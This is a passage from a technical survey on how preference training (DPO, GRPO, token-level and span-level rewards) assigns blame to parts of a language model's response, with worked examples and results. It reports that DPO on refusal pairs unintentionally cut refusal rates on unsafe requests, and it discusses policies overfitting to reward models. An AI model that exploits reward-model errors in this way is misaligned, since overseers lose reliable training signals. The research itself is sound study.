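The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, so it can improve while both become less likely. If the chosen response falls to 37% of its former probability and the rejected one to 0.7%, the gap grows by 4 in natural logarithms. The lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the drop in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

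They trace it to how a model computes its scores. The score of a token $z$ is the inner product $h \cdot W_z$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists of numbers. The list $h$ represents the text so far, and $W_z$ belongs to the token. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, where whatever the two words have in common cancels.

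A toy version with two numbers per word shows what can go wrong. Let the first number be 1 for negative words and −1 for positive ones, and let the second measure emphasis:

| | Negative or positive | Emphasis | Change in score per unit of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Never | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), which means "less emphatic" and has no component for saying no. Training on this difference makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", three units of training leave it with 30% on "No" and 70% on "Yes".

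Real models do something similar. Razin and colleagues trained three models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, then applied DPO to a single prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from as much as 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and variants of "Yes" were among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

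For longer responses, the similarity of the model's internal states matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $h_k^+$ is the internal state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h_k^-$ the same for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_k h_k^+\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_k h_k^-\Big) - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\|^2$$

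The score is 0 if the two sums are identical and negative if they have equal size but point in different directions. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. In UltraFeedback, the higher a set's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the falls. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, as in the bus summary example.

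One experiment used DPO to train two chat models to favor refusing unsafe requests over complying with them. Each model wrote two responses to each request. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on requests held back from training. The rejected refusals were acceptable responses that had lost to slightly better ones, and making them less likely also made the chosen refusals less likely.

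Another explanation for at least some of the fall is that developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before they start DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that the average DPO score of the starting model's own responses must then go down, because any change in the policy takes probability away from what it used to write. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models trained without this fine-tuning, so it can't explain all of the fall.

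These results complicate the case for near-identical pairs. A pair that differs only in the year isolates the fault well, but the verdict doesn't specify where the probability should go. "2022" and "2021" have much in common, and what remains after subtracting one from the other may favor some third year.

### Spillover to similar responses

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what one step of DPO would do if responses didn't influence one another. A response would become more likely if it won its comparisons more often than the model currently predicts, and less likely if it won less often. A response that appears only once in the data, as the winner, would always become more likely.

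They then tested this on a language model. After one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and an unrelated response hardly changed, as predicted. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, which the prediction did not include. When one step used many pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues think this happened partly because changing the likelihood of one response also changes that of similar responses. In the bus example, penalizing the summary with the wrong year could make correct summaries with the same caveat less likely.

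Yang and colleagues found that in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, changing the model in the direction that made the rejected response less likely also made the chosen one less likely. They propose multiplying the rejected response's score in the DPO loss by a factor below 1. This raises the probability of chosen responses but narrows the gap between chosen and rejected, so they recommend keeping the factor close to 1. Razin and colleagues found that training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen responses to the loss, although both prevented the drop. They also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there.

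GRPO has the same weakness. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) applied a single update to one math problem at a time and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. On some problems, the correct answers barely gained probability or even lost it, and many of them gained several times as much when the update left out the penalties on wrong answers. The worst affected problems had wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. Even so, dropping the penalties entirely lowered average performance by 1.3%. Lightening the penalties on selected tokens worked better than either keeping them in full or dropping them.

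### Averaged over many responses

One rejection may punish a good caveat, but the model will also include that caveat in summaries that users accept. If the responses come from the current policy, the average push on a token depends on

$$\text{mean reward with this token} - \text{mean reward over all tokens the model might write here}$$

where both means cover everything the model might write afterwards. This is the credit of the token in Zhang's sense, with the model's own habits as the alternative. The unrelated penalties drop out because, in any given context, they fall on all the possible tokens in proportion to how often the model writes them.

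Suppose 20% of summaries give the wrong year, "2021", and users reject all of those, along with one in sixteen of the others for unrelated reasons. A quarter of all summaries then fail, as in the group of four. On average, "2021" gets an advantage of −1.73 and the right year gets +0.43. A caveat that doesn't affect whether users reject a summary gets −1.73 in some summaries and +0.58 in others, but its average over 100 summaries is typically within about 0.1 of zero.

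Some of this averaging happens within a single group. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when several responses in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO in effect gives that opening the mean of their rewards. The result holds for the common variant that weights all tokens equally and makes one update per group. In a test on math problems with groups of six responses, 99.8% of groups had some shared opening. The result covers only openings that match word for word, so rewards for the same caveat at the end of two differently worded summaries aren't averaged this way.

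An opening's average reward also depends on how the model currently continues it. In an example from the same paper, three of six responses share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three receive 0.5 each. The opening averages 0.33 against 0.42 for the group, so GRPO makes it less likely, even though the best response begins with it. Making it less likely is correct for the current model, which usually goes wrong after that opening, but a model that had learned to continue it better might have kept it. Sullivan and Koller reduce the problem by dividing each token's update by the number of responses that share the token.

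Averaging rewards over many responses is a slow way to find a feature's effect when few responses lack that feature. If the assistant opens 99% of its summaries with a compliment, and the compliment lowers acceptance from 75% to 70%, summaries with the compliment earn an average reward only 0.0005 below the overall mean.

Penalties that spill over onto good steps can also outweigh the credit those steps earn elsewhere. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer's search, and GRPO penalized those searches along with the mistakes that followed. Good searches presumably lead to better answers than bad ones, so they should have gained on average. Instead, correct responses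 became less likely even while rewards were still rising, and after about step 120 the decline accelerated until the model wrote nonsense and training collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between right and wrong responses and to the outsized influence of wrong responses that the model assigns low probability. Their fix counteracts drops in the probability of the tokens responsible, and it improved results over plain GRPO by 45.2% on a 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% on a 7-billion-parameter one. PPO has been more stable on such tasks, so rewarding only the final answer doesn't by itself cause the collapse.

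Averaging also doesn't correct errors in the rewards. If a reward model wrongly learned to take 2 points off for caveats, it will do so in every response it scores, so more responses only make it more certain that the policy learns to leave caveats out. DPO doesn't generate new responses to average over, so what it learns depends on which differences recur in the collected pairs.

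## Experiments that infer which tokens were to blame

Since 2024, several research groups have tried to improve on the uniform penalty, which penalizes a true caveat as heavily as a wrong year. Their methods divide a response's score among its tokens or sentences without further input from the person who judged it. Each group reports better results than from training on the undivided score, but few have checked whether their method penalized the right words.

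### Dividing the reward model's score

Reward models are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. To compute its single score for a response, a reward model gives every token an *attention* weight, which sets how much that token contributes to the result. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to assign credit to each token. It takes the weights from the reward model's last layer, rescales them to add up to 1 over the response, and gives each token its weight times the score. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model has to compute the weights anyway.

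Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the whole score. If the bus summary scores below zero, even a passage that raised the score gets a penalty, which grows with the attention the reward model gave it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid it by having the reward model score the unfinished response after every token. Each token's credit is the change it makes to the predicted score:

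$$c_t = r(x, y_1, \dots, y_t) - r(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a reward model has wrongly learned to dislike caveats and can't tell that the year is wrong. It predicts a score of 0.4 from the request alone and gives the finished bus summary −0.8. The methods might then divide the score like this:

| Part of the summary | Predicted score so far | Even split over tokens | Split by attention | Change in predicted score |
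|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.3 |
| Findings up to "in March" | 1.0 | −0.32 | −0.24 | +0.9 |
| "2021" | 1.0 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.0 |
| Remaining findings | 1.2 | −0.35 | −0.04 | +0.2 |
| Caveat | −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.32 | −2.0 |

The last column adds up to −1.2 because it leaves out the 0.4 predicted from the request, which is the same for every response. It is the only column that gives the correct findings any credit, and it correctly identifies the caveat as what lowered this reward model's score. But if the user objected to the year, a policy trained on these credits will drop true caveats sooner than it otherwise would and keep getting years wrong.

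The example in *RED* has a similar weakness. A model is asked whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. It answers yes, and the word "Yes" gets the most credit. A careful reader might object to that word, since the animator Ub Iwerks helped create the character. The scores for unfinished text are also doubtful, because the reward model was trained on finished responses. A drop in the score mid-sentence may mean only that the sentence isn't finished.

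Chan and colleagues tested their method on three tasks and compared it with the undivided score and with an even split, which contains no information about blame at all. The average rewards during training were:

| Task and model | Undivided score | Even split | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
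| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, attention gained 0.77 points and the even split gained 0.66, so most of the gain came from giving rewards throughout the response, and little from knowing which tokens mattered. When the researchers made the film reviews longer, training on the undivided score often failed, while training on every divided version, including the even split, stayed stable. They explain that frequent rewards make it easier for PPO's second network to estimate how well a response is going. An AI judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the one trained on the undivided score 69% of the time, but didn't compare it with the model trained on the even split.

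Li and colleagues got different results on question answering, where splitting the score by attention did worse than ordinary PPO. In an earlier version of their paper, where the method is called R3HF, splitting the score evenly also did worse than PPO. R3HF's answers beat the starting model's in 65.5% of GPT-4's comparisons, compared with 56.5% for PPO and 64.5% for DPO, which has no explicit step for dividing the score. On a task that combined helpfulness with safety, R3HF raised GPT-4's win rates by only 1 and 2.5 percentage points over its two baselines. No people judged the answers.

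Both papers prove that dividing the score leaves the best policy unchanged, because the division is a form of potential-based reward shaping. This isn't evidence that the division blames the right tokens, since the proof would also hold for a split that put the whole penalty on the first word. Li and colleagues list it as an advantage that the division doesn't have to be optimal.

It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive with it or after it. Under an even split, a fatal error near the end lowers the reward of every earlier token, but the error itself receives only a small part of the penalty. *RED* avoids this problem because each token's credit depends only on the text up to that point.

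### Sentences before tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that assigning credit to smaller units of text isn't necessarily better. People judge claims, refusals and tone, which usually take at least a sentence to express. A noisy verdict on a whole response is poor evidence about individual tokens, and using it to assign credit to each one may amplify the noise.

Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and estimates the sentence's influence from how the reward model's score changes and how far the meaning shifts, as measured by the model's internal representation of the sentence. A formula from bargaining theory then converts these influences into shares of the total score, and is meant to keep any important sentence from getting almost nothing. Finally, a small network trained alongside the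 policy divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B with this method on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini compared its responses with those of three alternatives:

| Compared with | S2T-RLHF preferred | Other method preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided score | about 53% | 36.5% |
| Split by attention | 51.5% | 38.0% |
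| SCAR | about 48% | 43.1% |

SCAR uses Shapley values from game theory. A segment's credit is the average change in score when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the segments. Computing this exactly for 20 segments requires scoring about a million combinations, so SCAR estimates it from samples. When a reward model replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the lead over SCAR shrank to about two points.

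The evidence on how finely to assign credit is mixed. With aggressive training settings, a token-only version was more likely to become unstable early on than a sentence-only version. But GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method, which uses both, to the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, so the token step seems to help once the sentence step has limited the instability.

The bargaining formula makes more sense for praise than for blame. As with attention, every sentence's share has the same sign as the total. If nine sentences of a rejected summary are fine and one contains the error, all ten get a penalty. Because the formula is designed to divide the total fairly, it also makes it harder to assign most of the penalty to the faulty sentence.

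### Asking a language model about its own response

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, score tokens by drawing on what a language model has already learned about good and bad answers. They show a model its own response with two different instructions, one to rewrite it as a better answer and one to rewrite it as a worse answer. The model doesn't actually write anything. The method only looks up how probable each token of the original response would be under each instruction, and computes

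$$\hat r_t = \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{better}} + p_{\text{worse}}} - \frac{1}{2}$$

If "2021" has probability 0.1 under the instruction to improve the summary and 0.3 under the instruction to spoil it, its score is −0.25. A token that is equally likely under both scores zero. *T-REG* adds a term to the DPO loss that makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, while the preference pairs still determine which response counts as better.

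These scores add information to the verdict, but only about answers in general. The instructions define a better answer as "helpful, correct, coherent, concise" and a worse one as "unhelpful, incorrect, incoherent, verbose", so they count against long answers whatever the user wanted. If a user rejected a summary because it left out the passenger figures, the model would learn to leave out more.

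On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4's, the method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 47.0% with DPO to 50.8%. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult questions, the win rate rose from 35.9% to 40.3%. Gemma-2-9B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. A rival method that takes its token scores from a DPO-trained model and then runs PPO did better with Gemma on Arena-Hard, at 63.1% against 60.2%.

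*T-REG* gives its token term less weight for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. When Zhou and colleagues removed this weighting but kept the same token scores, Llama's result on Arena-Hard fell to 35.1%, slightly below plain DPO. The method's gain over DPO must therefore have depended at least partly on the weighting, not just on which tokens were blamed.

To see whether credit assignment had improved, the researchers looked at three examples. In one, the user wanted only the first letter of "Test" capitalized, but the model wrote the whole word in capitals. DPO gave the mistake a positive score and *T-REG* gave it a negative one. In the other two examples, *T-REG* also gave scores with the correct sign and DPO didn't. Zhou and colleagues say they knew of no benchmark for checking token scores, and they list the lack of a systematic test as a limitation.

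More recent work gives the model something specific to react to. In *self-distillation*, the model scores its own response a second time after reading feedback on it. If $z$ is the feedback, the reward for a token is

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, z)}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

Suppose the bus user had written "it was 2022, not 2021". Given that comment, the probability of "2021" might fall from 0.2 to 0.01, for a reward of −3.0, while the probabilities of the tokens in the compliment and the caveat would hardly change, so nearly all the blame would go to the year.

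Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what this reward measures. If the model's predictions with and without the feedback are consistent with each other, a token's reward is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of that feedback. Added over the whole response, the rewards come to

$$\log \frac{P(z \mid x, y)}{P(z \mid x)}$$

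A bare thumbs-down carries very little information. If it were the only feedback, the reward would measure only how each token changed the model's own forecast of a thumbs-down, much as *RED* tracks a reward model's forecast of the score.

Shen and colleagues also found that the raw signal gives too much credit to generic tokens. In a response to a coding problem, "import" and stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" got about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Their correction, CREDIT, shows the model the same response and feedback with an unrelated problem. Tokens that are still likely in that setting are probably generic, so the method subtracts part of their score. In the example, this left credit on problem-specific words such as "swap" and "contiguous" and penalized "median", which belonged to the wrong algorithm.

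The correction suits complaints about programming better than complaints about manners, because a stock compliment is also generic, and the compliment is what a user who complains about flattery objects to. Subtracting the whole generic part would remove much of the blame from the compliment. The researchers subtract only a tenth of the generic part, so the effect would be small at that setting.

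The experiments covered coding, science questions and tool use, with Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The method had the best overall results for both models and helped most with OLMo, the weaker one. Self-distillation without the correction had already beaten GRPO by a wide margin on the science questions. But GRPO used only whether each answer was right, while the self-distilled models were given the correct answer, so the methods differed in how much information they had as well as in how they divided the blame. None of the feedback came from people's comments, so the bus example is a guess about how the method would handle them.

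### Where new evidence comes from

If one user rejects the bus summary because of the year and another because of the compliment, a method that has only the response and the click must divide the blame the same way for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Adding attention weights or rewritten sentences doesn't help, because they come from a model that has no information about which user objected to what.

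Redistribution can still be useful on average. A reward model trained on thousands of verdicts may have learned to associate flattery with rejection, and *RED* can then move the penalty to the compliment instead of spreading it over the findings. This lets the policy more quickly pick up what the reward model has learned, including its mistakes. Chan and colleagues worry that better optimization could also make a policy overfit to its reward model. They didn't see this in their experiments but hadn't studied it fully.

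New evidence about which tokens were at fault has to come from outside the model that divides the score among them, such as from a person. The best-known case for human labels on each step is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. Their labelers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to math problems, stopping at the first mistake in each solution.

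The researchers trained one reward model on the step labels and another on whether the final answers were correct. Each then chose among 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, the team also ran a smaller, better controlled comparison, with a large reward model supplying the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels worked better there too. The team didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so these results only cover choosing between finished solutions.

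Later work found that the labels didn't have to come from people. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, which has the model finish a solution several times from each step and labels the step correct if enough of the attempts reach the right answer. VinePPO uses the same idea during training, replacing PPO's second network with the average result of several fresh continuations. It outperformed PPO on two sets of math problems. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length from rewards for correct final answers, without step labels.

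A sum of step scores can also hide a serious error among safe steps that contribute nothing. Zhang reports that PURE, a 2025 method, therefore values a solution by its worst remaining step.

Reruns provide evidence that redistribution can't. If 6 of 10 continuations succeed from before a step and only 1 of 10 from after it, the step probably did harm, whatever score a reward model gives it. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more continuations. A fall from 60% to 50% requires nearly 400 from each point for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, or about 8,000 for a response with 20 steps. Zhang adds that feeding the text back into a model doesn't exactly resume the original computation, so researchers should repeat supposedly identical reruns to measure the noise.

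The method also needs something that can judge each new ending. A program can check the answer to a math problem, or check the year of the council's approval against the town's report, but it can't judge the compliment. If a reward model scores the new endings, the reruns give more detail about what raises or lowers its score, but no new information about the user's opinion. Even with a perfect checker, reruns measure only whether a step lowered the chance of success, so a wrong step that the model usually corrects later will look harmless.

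### How often researchers check the credit

Zhang audited 42 papers that propose ways to assign credit in language models. The sample wasn't random, and the counts are of what the papers reported:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for the whole response or task | 40 |
| A test that removes or changes the credit method | 39 |
| Full match of model, data and budget with the comparison | 19 |
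| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

This count doesn't cover whether papers checked that credit went to the right tokens or steps. The closest item is the test that removes the credit method, which 39 papers include. If performance falls without the method, the method was useful, but that doesn't show it credited the right tokens or steps, because an even split or a rule unrelated to blame can also help. For example, Zhang describes a method called CARL that updated a model only at the decisions where the model was most uncertain, and matched full training with 72% fewer updates. Zhang notes that this uncertainty doesn't measure how much a decision contributed to the result.

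Half the papers report no uncertainty and fewer than half fully match their comparisons, so an improvement of a point or two could easily come from luck or tuning. Splitting the score by attention did better than leaving it undivided in the paper that introduced the method, but worse in *RED*. The survey also misdescribes *RED* as training a separate probe on the reward model, when *RED* uses the reward model as it is.

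Zhang recommends using real reruns to check any model that assigns credit, and calls for a shared set of tasks with known branching points. A simpler test would be to plant errors. Researchers could take a thousand summaries that people had accepted, change one date in each, keep those that people then rejected, and count how often a method put the most blame on the changed date. In a summary of 450 tokens, a random guess would be right about twice in a thousand. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues did something similar when they altered a salary in a summary, but only for a few examples. The test would work well for dates and salaries but would be harder to run for compliments, because some people would like having one added to their summary.

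## Experiments in which people mark the faulty passage

If the user who rejected the bus summary had highlighted the opening compliment, the developer would know where at least one fault was. Since 2023, several groups have trained models on such highlights, and these models usually do better than models trained on whole-response verdicts. But the highlights often come with other information, such as a stated reason or a better replacement text, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from knowing the location.

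### A separate reward for each kind of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had crowdworkers mark errors in answers that a small language model wrote from Wikipedia passages. They trained one reward model for each of three kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Unit that gets a reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, up to a comma or semicolon | 0.3 |
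| False or unverifiable statement | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The first two reward models give +1 to a unit without an error and −1 to a unit with one. Apart from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j)$$

where $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $T_j^k$ is the last token of unit $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each reward arrives at the end of the passage it concerns.

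In the bus summary, the sentence with the wrong year would lose 0.5. The compliment would lose 0.3 for irrelevance but gain 0.5 if the fact model found nothing false in it, so including it would still raise the total reward by 0.2. Even after people mark the faults, researchers have to decide how much each should count. When the researchers removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages.

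Human evaluators found fewer errors of each kind in answers from the model trained with this method than in answers from a model given ordinary preference training. On overall quality, they preferred the first model's answers in 61 of 200 comparisons (30.5%) and the second's in 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

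The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the workers said what type of error they had found and wrote corrected answers that helped train the completeness model. In a second experiment, which aimed to make GPT-2 less toxic, finer rewards helped although nobody marked anything. A program scored the text after each sentence, and the reward was the drop in its toxicity score, much as *RED* rewards changes in a predicted score. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with these rewards, and to 0.130 when the program scored only the finished text.

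### Rewriting what people disliked

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) turned annotators' highlights into preference pairs. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four annotators read the answers in pairs, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list and said which answer was better. Across 277 answers, they highlighted 1,303 spans they disliked and 145 they liked. The spans averaged about 80 words, so many must have covered a whole paragraph or more.

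The same Llama model then rewrote each response one disliked span at a time, from left to right. It received all the annotator's highlights and reasons, and could change nearby text if the repair required it. A response with five disliked spans became a chain of six versions, and each rewrite served as the chosen response in a pair with the version before it.

The researchers compared several ways of making pairs from this material. Human judges made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an AI judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The scores are Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

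| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on the final rewrites only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs of two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

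By these ratings, the model trained on all the stepwise edits would beat the one trained on ordinary pairs about 73% of the time, but it would beat the one trained on full rewrites only 53% of the time. The human ratings are imprecise. The 95% interval for the gap between stepwise edits and ordinary pairs runs from 4 to 247 points, and the intervals for the gaps between stepwise edits and both single edits and full rewrites include zero. The AI judge's ratings are more precise and also place single edits clearly below stepwise edits, but they don't show a clear difference between full rewrites and stepwise edits either.

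### Better text or better-placed blame

A pair made from a full rewrite combines all the repairs, about five on average, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Training on these pairs still worked nearly as well as training on the stepwise pairs. This suggests that much of the gain came from having a better chosen response, one the model would rarely have written on its own. In an ordinary pair, the chosen response is just the better of two attempts and may have most of the same faults as the rejected one.

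However, a full rewrite still localizes some of the blame, because the model was told to repair the disliked spans and keep the length roughly the same. With the same number of pairs, the sampled stepwise edits did as well as the full rewrites, although each stepwise pair contained only one repair. First edits alone did worse, perhaps because they always came from the earliest disliked span and so covered fewer kinds of fault.

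Before preference training, the researchers also fine-tuned the models trained on rewrites on the final rewrites, which they couldn't do for ordinary pairs without using the highlights. This stage didn't improve the score by itself (1377, compared with 1383 for the untrained model), but it may have made the later preference training more effective. A fairer test would give the ordinary-pair model the same stage. Another useful control would have the model rewrite its answers without highlights, to show how much of the improvement depended on the annotators.

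*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better chosen responses or smaller differences between chosen and rejected responses matter more in training, though without human highlights. GPT-4 Turbo either revised answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct or wrote its own from scratch, and the results served as the chosen responses, with Llama's original answers as the rejected ones. When Llama was trained on these pairs with the same objective, the revisions raised its best score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions, by 7.65 points, while the new answers lowered it by 1.70. When Llama was instead fine-tuned to imitate the chosen responses, the new answers raised the score by 2.45 points and the revisions by 0.65. The new answers presumably did worse in the paired training because they differed from Llama's answers in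 many irrelevant ways.

The evidence that location alone helps is clearer outside chat. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) trained a video generator on pairs that started from the same real clip, so each second of one video corresponded to the same second of the other. People chose the better version second by second, and in over 60% of pairs each video won at least one second. When the researchers replaced these choices with a single majority vote for each pair, the visual quality score fell from 0.376 to 0.342, almost the same as the 0.341 they got when people judged whole clips. The videos were of the same kind in each case, so the gain came from knowing which seconds were better. Two separately written summaries don't line up like this, although a summary and its edited version do.

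In machine translation, professional translators have been marking errors for years to evaluate systems. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used these marks to train a 602-million-parameter model on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations. Their method makes the words before the first error more likely and ignores correct words after it, because those follow text that the model should no longer write. For each marked span, the loss is

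$$-|w|\log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

where $w$ is the severity of the error and $p_{\text{span}}$ is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens.

This formula accounts for marked spans that include correct tokens. Suppose a translator marks "disguise", which the model writes as "dis" with probability 0.3 and then "guise" with probability 0.99. The mistake is "dis", since "guise" is the natural way to finish the word. A separate loss of $-\log(1-p)$ for each token would push down the score of "guise" about three times as hard as that of "dis", whereas the span loss pushes "dis" down 70 times as hard as "guise".

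On English–German, the method significantly beat every alternative, including DPO on pairs built from the same marks and a version that penalized the whole translation if it contained any error. That version used the same translations without the error locations, so it is a good control. On Chinese–English, no alternative was significantly better, but some were about as good. The scores came from automatic metrics, one of which had been trained on the same translators' marks.

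### When stepwise pairs break training

CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on stepwise pairs could make the model degenerate catastrophically, which fits the finding that near-identical pairs can lower the probability of both responses. The researchers tried four training objectives and used separate validation data to choose between them. DPO performed best only for ordinary pairs. For every kind of rewrite, the best objective was APO-down, which is designed to lower the probability of both responses, but that of the rejected one more.

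D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-down for models that are already better than the chosen responses, and Llama got worse when they trained it this way on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions. APO-down may have suited CH-Wang and colleagues' models because they had already learned from the final rewrites. The chosen response in a stepwise pair also usually contains faults that later steps repair, so making that response more likely would reinforce those faults. CH-Wang and colleagues add that some intermediate versions may be worse than the previous ones, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style.

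### What marking costs

Highlighting takes little extra time when annotators already have to read carefully. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, people spent 455 seconds per pair of responses when they highlighted passages, gave reasons and made a final choice, compared with 419 seconds when they only made the choice. They made about ten highlights per pair, with nearly four reasons each, which they could hardly have done in the extra 36 seconds. Marking probably replaced some of the time they would otherwise have spent weighing the two responses. In the 2023 study, workers took about six minutes to mark up one answer, and about the same time to compare four.

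*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the annotator clicks on the first wrong token and picks or types a replacement, and the model continues from there. In a test with only three annotators and 21 prompts, the median time per response was 330 seconds, compared with 336 for ranking four responses and 681 for editing a response by hand. StepFun, the company behind the tool, has since used it to collect about 388,000 corrections in work on images, audio and software agents, far more than the 1,303 disliked spans, and has released 7,491 annotation sessions. The researchers haven't yet tested whether training on the corrections helps.

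All these times are for paid annotators. A thumbs-down takes a second, and a user who has already left the conversation won't spend seven minutes highlighting passages. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest letting users mark one or two spans instead of giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This would presumably take much less time than full highlighting, but they haven't tried it.

### When people mark different passages

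CH-Wang and colleagues' four annotators all worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If both choices were equally common, two annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible.

By contrast, Wu, Hu and colleagues found more agreement on specific errors than on preferences. Exact span boundaries matched poorly in this study too, but two workers agreed on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence had a factual error in 92%. Random marking would have produced about 50% agreement on the first question. The workers had passed a qualification test and were given definitions, source passages and a reference answer, whereas the annotators in the later study marked whatever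 they personally liked or disliked.

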